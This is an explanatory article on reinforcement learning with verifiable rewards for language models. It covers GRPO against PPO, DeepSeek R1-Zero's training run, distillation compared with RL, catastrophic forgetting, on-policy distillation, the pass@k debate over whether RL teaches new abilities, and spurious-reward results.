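GRPO is a simplified form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. PPO uses the same ratio and clipping, but it gets its advantages from a second neural network, called the value model or critic. This network takes a partly written answer and predicts the reward the finished answer will earn. If the prediction is 0.3 at some point and the answer turns out to be correct, the tokens from there on did better than expected.

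A value model is attractive because it can give different tokens different advantages. If a solution is going well until a mistake on line six, a good value model's estimate will drop there. GRPO can't do this because it computes only one advantage for the whole rollout.

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. According to the lecture notes, a standard PPO setup uses four large models: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference model. Using a checker removes the need for the reward model, and GRPO also removes the value model.

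DeepSeek also thinks it is nearly impossible for the value model to predict from the early part of a long chain of thought whether the final answer will be right. A model that has learned to revise its work may make a mistake early on and correct it later.

PPO and GRPO also handle drift differently. PPO normally subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so longer answers accumulate more penalty. DeepSeek says this may stop a model's answers from growing, since training tries to maximize the total reward. GRPO puts the penalty in the objective, outside the reward.

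DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. The result depended on a PPO setting called λ (lambda). PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly matched it with λ at 1.0. DeepSeek includes the same comparison in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of its paper published in *Nature*.

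λ controls how far the final reward reaches back through the answer. At 1.0, every token's advantage is the actual reward minus the value model's prediction at that point. At 0.95, the weight of the actual reward shrinks by 5% for each token between it and the token being scored. It is down to half after about 14 tokens and to 0.6% after 100. Almost everything in a long solution then depends on the value model's predictions, with hardly any direct influence from the checker. This probably explains much of the difference, since those predictions are unreliable for long reasoning.

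DeepSeek, which invented GRPO, ran the comparison on one fairly small model and one task. The evidence here that GRPO uses fewer computing resources and is easier to set up is stronger than the evidence that it produces better models. DeepSeek says that well-tuned PPO can do about as well.

### R1-Zero's run

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, using about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek counts this as 1.6 passes over its questions, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that Lambert describes as typical. The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek estimates that it cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour and excluding what it had already spent on the base model.

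R1-Zero's final accuracy of 77.9% on AIME 2024, up from 15.6%, is an average over 64 sampled answers to each question. When DeepSeek instead took the model's most common answer to each question, accuracy was 86.7%. The first version of the paper also reported 86.7% for the most common answer, but a lower accuracy of 71.0% for single answers.

DeepSeek also tracked the model's accuracy on MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. It rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. GRPO would produce this pattern even without deliberately ordering the questions. Once the model solves a kind of problem every time, all the answers in those groups are correct and the groups stop contributing to training, so harder problems supply most of the remaining signal.

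The average answer also grew from roughly 1,000 tokens early in training to more than 10,000 by the end, according to the lecture notes. The reward did not depend on length. But if rollouts that try a second approach or check a result are correct more often than others in their group, they get positive advantages, and the model becomes more likely to write that way.

DeepSeek slightly overstates its case when it attributes the growth in answer length entirely to the model's own adaptation. DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The way GRPO averages over tokens may also have made some answers longer than necessary.

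To measure how the reasoning changed, DeepSeek asked three people to list words that suggest reflection, and the final list had ten, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". These words became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one rollout, partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began to go over its steps again.

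Some of this increase may just reflect longer answers, since the surge in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek raised the length limit. Word counts also can't show whether the checking was useful. They mainly show that the model's style changed without examples to copy, and the accuracy figures are better evidence that it improved.

### How the success rate changes

R1-Zero is a single run, so it doesn't show whether GRPO generally raises a model's success rate. Mroueh studied this question mathematically for rewards of 0 or 1 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

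The 2025 version simplifies GRPO by leaving out clipping and assuming that in each round the policy reaches the exact optimum of the objective before the model writes new rollouts. At that optimum, the policy's probabilities are the reference model's, with those of all correct answers multiplied by one factor and those of all wrong answers by a smaller one, then rescaled to add up to 1.

This gives a rule for the success rate on a single question. Let p₀ be the reference model's success rate, pₙ the rate after n rounds, and sₙ₋₁ the standard deviation of the rewards in the previous round. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

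pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp( 1/(β · sₙ₋₁) )

The left side is the odds of success, and the last factor is always greater than 1. So the odds after any round are better than the reference model's, as long as the reference model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If the success rate converges, it converges to a value higher than where it started. This is the paper's central result, which Mroueh calls success amplification.

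The question in the worked example has a success rate of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and a standard deviation of 0.433. With β set to 1, the first round of training multiplies those odds by exp(1/0.433), or about 10, which gives odds of about 3.4 to 1 and a success rate of 77%. Later rounds add less, and the rate levels off at around 81%, where the penalty for drifting balances the reward. With β at 0.5, the first round raises the rate to 97% and the second to nearly 100%.

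The success rate can stay above its starting point and still fall from one round to the next. Mroueh found that the rate was unstable with β at 5 and a starting rate of 0.1%, and the formula shows why. Successes are so rare at first that their advantages are very large, and the rate jumps to about 35%. The advantages are then much smaller, so the pull toward the reference model outweighs them and the rate drops to about 0.15% before jumping again. Mroueh proves that the rate converges if it starts close enough to a stable value and β is large enough for that value, but there can be more than one such value.

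The formula overestimates how fast real training improves the model. With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, it predicts that a single round would raise the success rate to almost 100% on any question the model could sometimes solve, whereas real training makes thousands of small updates. Mroueh also shows that if the gap between real and ideal training stays small, the final success rate will be close to the predicted one. The proof doesn't establish whether the gap stays small in a large run.

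Success here means that the checker accepts the answer, so the result also covers nonsense that happens to reach the right answer. The ICML version also examines how noisy feedback can hurt learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues ask when a checker's mistakes only slow learning and when they reverse it.

Mroueh tested the theory on a model with half a billion parameters, training it on GSM8K with 16 rollouts per question. Its average success rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh also tracked the success rate on a few of these questions during training. The rate rose quickly to 100% on some and swung up and down on others, much as the formula predicts. If the starting rate is zero, the odds are also zero, and multiplying them by any factor leaves them at zero. In the experiment, the questions that the model never solved at the start barely improved.

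## How does learning from a checker differ from copying worked solutions?

A model can learn from a worked solution to a problem it has never solved, but it can't learn from a checker until one of its attempts succeeds, because only successful attempts are rewarded. Like most differences between the two methods, this one follows from their update rules.

### The two update rules

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two losses side by side, leaving out GRPO's clipping and drift penalty:

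copying: loss = −average of log π(y | x), where y comes from someone else's solutions

checker: loss = −average of A(x, y) · log π(y | x), where y comes from the model itself

The two differ only in who wrote the answer y and in the advantage A, which weights each answer.

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score. Copying a worked solution raises the score of the solution's next token by an amount proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. The increase is about ten times as large for a token with probability 0.001 as for one with probability 0.9. Copying therefore changes the model most where the solution departs from what the model would have written.

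Training with a checker gives a token the same push as copying a worked solution does, multiplied by the advantage, but only when the model writes that token. If a token has a probability of 0.001, the model writes it about once in a thousand tries, so the average push is only about 0.001 times the advantage. RLVR mainly shifts probability among things the model already does, and it can take a very long time to find a step the model is unlikely to write.

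Copying is also more stable. The solutions stay the same from one pass to the next, and the loss can't fall below zero. In RLVR the model generates its own training data, so a bad update produces worse data for the next one. Negative advantages can also keep pushing a token's probability toward zero.

A model that copies worked solutions learns the demonstrator's habits as well as the method. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, warns that a student can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. It compares copying to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Similarly, after one early mistake, the model is in a situation its training never covered, and it makes further mistakes. In RLVR, the model learns from its own complete attempts, but the only feedback is whether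 each one succeeded.

### How much each attempt teaches

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward carries on average 1 bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Late in R1-Zero's training, the model wrote an average of more than 10,000 tokens for each reward. Copying worked solutions gives feedback at every token, and with a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens, each one could in principle carry up to 17 bits.

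In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that RL is inefficient because each sample takes far more computation to produce and, for most of training, contains much less information.

This argument makes it hard to see why RLVR works as well as it does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses this puzzle. Part of the answer is probably that the bits aren't equally useful, since copying also teaches wording, while the checker's single bit is entirely about whether the answer was right.

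A checker's right-or-wrong verdict is only informative on suitable questions. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), developers who start RL from a base model typically have to choose problems that match the model's ability, or the gains level off.

### Human-written and model-written reasoning

DeepSeek objects in *DeepSeek-R1* that human solutions leave out reflection and checking. It also says that models trained on a strong model's output consistently beat those trained directly on human data, but the paper's table of distilled models includes none trained on human solutions.

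Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, compared training on human-written solutions with training on a reasoning model's solutions. They asked volunteers, all former math competitors, to solve 50 contest problems and record their thinking in great detail. For the same problems, they collected solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Both sets averaged roughly 3,000 tokens per solution. They then fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set and tested it on 256 problems from recent contests, with 64 attempts at each.

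| Training data | Solutions | Accuracy of one attempt (%) | Accuracy of the most common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, right answers | 50 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| QwQ, wrong answers | 50 | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| Human, first version | 50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human, fourth version | 50 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Human, fourth version, edited by a language model | 50 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary chat model, shown examples of long reasoning | 4,953 | 11.5 | 14.5 |

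A larger math model without long reasoning got 11.7% on single attempts. The model fine-tuned on only twenty QwQ solutions got 17.1%. Fine-tuning on any version of the human solutions left it at less than half the larger model's accuracy.

The volunteers had tried to supply what DeepSeek says human solutions lack. In their second version they added headings such as "But wait..." to mark mistakes and obstacles. In the third they worked through simple special cases first, and in the fourth they put the steps in the order someone might discover them in. None of these revisions did better than the first version, though DeepSeek may well be right that something is missing. Du and colleagues also deleted the ten most common phrases such as "But wait..." from QwQ's solutions, and accuracy barely changed, at 18.7%.

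Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for the model to learn a consistent pattern from 50 examples. QwQ's text may also have been easier to learn because QwQ and the student come from the same family of models.

The result is narrow, since it rests on 50 problems and one base model. Even QwQ's solutions didn't make smaller versions of the base model outperform the larger math model. On the much easier GSM8K problems, Uesato and colleagues had found that human solutions worked about as well as a model's own.

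### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also compared copying with RL on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one version of the model with more than 10,000 steps of RL on math, code and science problems. It fine-tuned another, without RL, on the about 800,000 samples it had made for R1. All figures are percentages.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
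| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. Copying R1's output is clearly the better choice for someone who already has it and wants a good 32-billion-parameter model.

But somebody has to produce that output first. R1's reasoning came from RL on a much larger model, and human solutions did not work as a substitute, at least in Du's experiment. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU hours to create the fine-tuning data and 142,000 to train R1-Zero and R1. Thinking Machines Lab describes RL as a search for strategies that uses most of its compute to try things out. Once the search has found a good strategy, distillation can teach it without repeating the intermediate steps.

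The distilled model also scored below its teacher, which reached 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek concludes that further progress may still require stronger base models and more RL. However, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that copying from a stronger model can give a student reasoning patterns that its own RL would not have found.

Small models have particular trouble with RL. In DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the answers grew longer and more repetitive without getting more accurate on AIME. Size wasn't the only factor, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in math did improve. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this base model because it was released in August 2024, before o1, so its training data would contain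 no output from reasoning models.

### Does copying only memorize?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a January 2025 paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, states a popular claim in its title. They trained models on text and image tasks, then tested them with changed instructions or visual inputs. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did well on the original tasks but often failed on the altered ones, where models trained with RL did better. The RL started from a fine-tuned model, so the experiment compared SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

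*MEM1* (2025) found a similar gap with an agent that answers several questions within one task. The RL version trained only on tasks with two questions, while the fine-tuned version trained on tasks with one, two and three. With one point for each correct answer, the RL version scored 1.63 on tasks with six questions and the fine-tuned version scored 0.09. On tasks with 16 questions, the scores were 1.90 and 0, so even the RL version got fewer than two of the 16 right.

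There is also a theoretical reason to expect some memorization from fine-tuning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyzes models that learn to find routes through a network of points. Fine-tuning teaches the model which point tends to come next in the training data, given the current position and destination. Even if the data has routes from A to B and from B to C, the model may not combine them to get from A to C.

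*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* repeats Chu's setup with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and General Points, a card game with arithmetic. Early in fine-tuning, the models could follow altered instructions, but they soon lost this ability. The paper hypothesizes that the models learned to connect particular wording with particular moves because every training example used the same prompt template. If so, the loss came partly from the training data.

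Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons also gave fine-tuning too little data. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on math with RL, using eight rollouts per question, its average score on 12 tasks outside math rose from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per question did about as well as RL in math but worse on the other tasks.

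RL had used about 138,000 rollouts, so Hou and colleagues then fine-tuned on the same number of solutions, including about 98,000 with wrong answers. Fine-tuning now generalized about as well as RL. The best mixture, with 90% of the solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, generalized better. They attribute the gain to rare solution methods, which small datasets tend to miss.

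Some of the original gap may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per question scored 1.1%. That is far worse than guessing, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in the expected format.

Hou's experiments make the slogan hard to defend as a general rule. But they don't show that fine-tuning can replace RL, because most of the best dataset came from a model already trained with RL.

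### What the model forgets

Training on a new task can damage abilities the model already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions and software tool use, trying dozens of settings for fine-tuning and for RL. They then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had lost almost none of their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models had forgotten a lot, especially after training on math.

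One explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers, and RL lets the model keep the ones it already favored. For example, a small network sees a handwritten digit and has to indicate whether it is even or odd. If the digit is even, any even number counts as correct.

Suppose the network answers 4 with probability 0.3, 8 with probability 0.1, and otherwise gives an odd number, which is wrong. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling gives 4 a probability of 0.75 and 8 a probability of 0.25, with a KL divergence of 0.92 from the original network. If the training labels are always 8, copying them perfectly also makes the network always right, but the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting point.

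Divergence on the new task also predicted forgetting well. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models.

To find out which part of RL limited forgetting, the experiments included a version that ignores failed attempts. This amounts to copying the model's own correct answers, much as in STaR, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used both good and bad examples from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depended on who had written the text, and penalizing failures made little difference. Fine-tuning on the output of an RL-trained model also matched RL.

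In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) challenge this conclusion. They trained 1-billion-parameter students to match the token probabilities of 8-billion-parameter teachers. They separately varied whether the student or the teacher generated the text and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At a low learning rate, average scores on other tasks moved by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the text made little difference.

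These findings conflict less than they seem to, because large updates and unfamiliar text can both move a model far from where it started. Piskorz and colleagues used teachers from the same model family as the students, so the teachers' text was probably more familiar to the students than the outside solutions in Shenfeld's experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best results from many settings, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap they found. Both teams worked with small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their rule holds for the largest ones.

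Training a model to copy text can make it worse even when the model wrote the text. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the model had written, it got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company attributes this to small random differences in each batch, which change the model so that the stored answers no longer match what it would write.

### A teacher that scores the student's own attempts

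On-policy distillation combines parts of both methods. The student writes an attempt, as in RLVR, but a stronger teacher model replaces the checker and scores every token.

| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | Every token | Worked solutions |
| RLVR | The student | One score per attempt | A checker and occasional success |
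| On-policy distillation | The student | Every token | A stronger teacher |

The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward for a token:

reward = log π_teacher − log π_student

Suppose a student model working on Beth's cookies writes that a dozen is 10. If the student gave "10" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.005, the reward for that token is log(0.005/0.5), or about −4.6. The student then correctly calculates from this that eight dozens make 80 cookies, or 5 each. Those later tokens receive very little penalty, because the teacher also gives them high probability after the mistake. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same negative advantage.

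Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example from a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student model treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The teacher model penalized the tokens that began this wrong line of thought, but not the wrong answer at the end.

On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL. The Qwen team started from a distilled model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In a smaller test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps. As with ordinary distillation, though, the teacher had to be trained with RL first.

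On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model lost during further training. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on a mix of company documents and chat data, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

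Fu, Huang and colleagues report that the method has become common in training reasoning models and agents, including Qwen3 and GLM-5. However, the teacher has to judge text that it might never have written, and *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that developers need to check how reliable its scores are on such text. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of research on the method's failures, calls the token-by-token score surprisingly brittle on long tasks. Thinking Machines Lab describes the reward as "unhackable" because a student can only score well by behaving as the teacher would, but this also means the student learns the teacher's mistakes.

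It is less clear how much the student gains from training on text it wrote itself. In Piskorz's experiments, the best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Students trained on their own text did better on harder versions of Countdown, an arithmetic game, but that lead did not reliably persist after a later round of RLVR.

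## Does the checker teach new abilities or bring out old ones?

A checker can only reward correct answers that the model already writes occasionally, so RLVR might make those answers more frequent without teaching the model new abilities. Researchers have argued about this since April 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k.

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try,

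pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails 256 times in a row with probability 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so its pass@256 is 99.4%. If training raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points, but pass@256 hardly changes, because the model could already solve the problem given enough tries.

Pass@k can even fall while pass@1 rises. If a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, its average pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If the trained model always solves five of them and never solves the other five, both figures are 50%. A single attempt is now five times as likely to succeed on average, but the model can no longer solve half of the problems.

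Researchers use pass@k at large k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all. The estimate is necessarily rough, because even random typing would eventually produce every solution given unlimited tries.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University, started the dispute. The team compared models before and after RLVR, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on math, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single try per problem. With tens or hundreds of tries, when one correct answer was enough, the base models usually caught up and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of math and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries.

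One of their runs used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. They tested the model on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection, and on MATH-500. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
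| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points. On the new problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, mostly after step 150, when pass@1 had nearly stopped rising. These losses are small next to the gains in pass@1. More surprisingly, so much training hardly raised pass@256, apart from a one-point gain on MATH-500 that later disappeared.

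The lists of solved problems also overlap heavily. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one range of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. It was about the same as for the base model's own typical answers, though they tested only two problems. The choice of algorithm made little difference. With each of the six they tried, including PPO and GRPO, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Loss of variety in the trained model's answers explains only part of the result, because the trained model still fell behind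 the base model when they sampled from it more randomly to compensate.

One proposed reason RLVR stays so close to the base model is that language has far too many possible token sequences to explore at random. A Go program can start from random moves and discover strategies that nobody showed it, but RLVR has to start from what the base model already tends to write.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

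Pass@k may overstate the base model's ability, because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR. There were too many solutions for people to check, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judge each one several times and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. The base model caught up, as before, when only the answer had to be right. But the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when the reasoning had to be right too, at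 every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024. The 2025 exam came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorized it.

The advantage did not appear on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and another contest set, the base model reached sound solutions within a few tries, which left little room for improvement. On Minerva, the trained model was no better than the base model. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model's data, which contained only math problems with whole-number answers, while many Minerva questions are about physics and have answers in other forms.

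They also explain how checking only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning reaches it 20% of the time, and 30% of the rollouts are sound. Then 41% of the answers are right, and GRPO's formula gives sound rollouts an average advantage of +1.00 and flawed ones −0.43, so training favors sound reasoning on average. This stops working if flawed reasoning reaches the right answer just as often. After 180 steps of their own run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flaws.

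Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' correct solutions to problems they solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing probably inflates the base model's score on short-answer exams, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

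Wen and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from programming. The model trained in AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 project, kept a lead on newer LiveCodeBench problems.

### Longer training and harder problems

The runs that Yue and colleagues studied may have been too short and narrow. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a model for longer on more varied tasks. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as math, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL reported new reasoning patterns after longer training but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. The improvements came on artificial reasoning tasks that the base model did badly on, which suggests that what the base model has already learned matters as much as the length of the run.

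This is hard to test with ordinary models because outsiders rarely know what was in their training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models, with 100 million parameters each, from scratch on 10 billion tokens of software-generated arithmetic word problems with stories about zoo animals or schools. Because every step of each solution was known, the researchers could control the difficulty and count an attempt as correct only if all its steps were right, so lucky answers can't explain their results.

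The base model trained on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Given 128 tries, it solved nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples, using a different difficulty range in each run.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problem lengths it used. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. But on longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had trained on.

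Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR extends what a model can solve only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of the model's ability. The model usually fails these problems on one try but sometimes solves them given many. Training on easier problems only makes the model more reliable, while much harder problems produce hardly any correct rollouts to reward.

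The model also needed some familiarity with the setting of a problem. In another experiment, the base model was pretrained on long problems in one kind of story but only two-operation problems in a second kind. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RLVR did not transfer the model's skill to it. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations. On the longer problems, many of the correct solutions had a different structure from those in the familiar setting, so the model was not just reusing old solutions with different nouns.

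Mid-training, a round of ordinary next-token training on harder problems before the reinforcement learning, also helped. For the same amount of computation, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

These experiments used tiny models and one family of arithmetic problems. The "new" ability was joining familiar operations into longer chains, and the experiments don't show RLVR teaching an operation the model had never seen. Still, they offer a good explanation for the conflicting results. Pretraining data already contains a lot of math and code, so tests on those subjects tend to find little change at large k, while artificial tasks leave the model more to learn.

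*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026) describes a "multiplicative barrier", meaning that the chance of getting a whole solution right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete all 50 about once in 70,000 tries, so its pass@256 is only 0.4%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 7.7% of the time and pass@256 is practically 100%. In this example, training gives the model a new ability by making it more reliable at steps it could already do.

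### Where the lost problems go

If RLVR can enable a model to solve new problems, pass@256 should sometimes rise during ordinary training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that these gains do occur but are hidden by larger losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with eight rollouts per question. If one rollout in eight is right, the success rate is probably near 12.5%, and pass@256 is already close to 100%. Further training on that question can hardly raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model writes.

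Most of the training was on questions like this. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass over the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. A fall in the total number of solvable problems is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned nothing new. When they updated the model only on questions with no correct rollouts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO gives no training signal on such questions, so they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which made those answers less likely and left more probability for everything else.

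A method based on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3% (from 16 problems to 19), while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The method was less reliable than GRPO on a single attempt, with a pass@1 of 9.9% compared with 10.8%.

Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is beyond a model. If the model's true success rate is 0.1%, there is a 77% chance that all 256 attempts will fail. The base model could probably already solve some of the newly solved problems, but only very rarely. Chen and colleagues also used only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

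Other papers support parts of both positions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that RLVR can destroy abilities the base model had, particularly on problems that the base model rarely solves in one try but can solve in many. The paper tests a method for preventing this loss by keeping the trained model close to the base model, but does not present it as a way to discover new solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RLVR changed what models wrote without reshaping how they internally represented arithmetic errors. This supports the view that RLVR brings out old abilities, but only for one narrow kind of ability.

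Together with the controlled study, these results show that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves, at least by combining skills it already has. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training, because the usual choice of problems seems to waste much of the effort.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a case where it hardly mattered whether the checker could tell right answers from wrong ones, although everything above assumes that a model improves because the checker can. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the change in its accuracy on MATH-500.

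| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| The required format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

In one model family, random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. Other families, including Llama and OLMo, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

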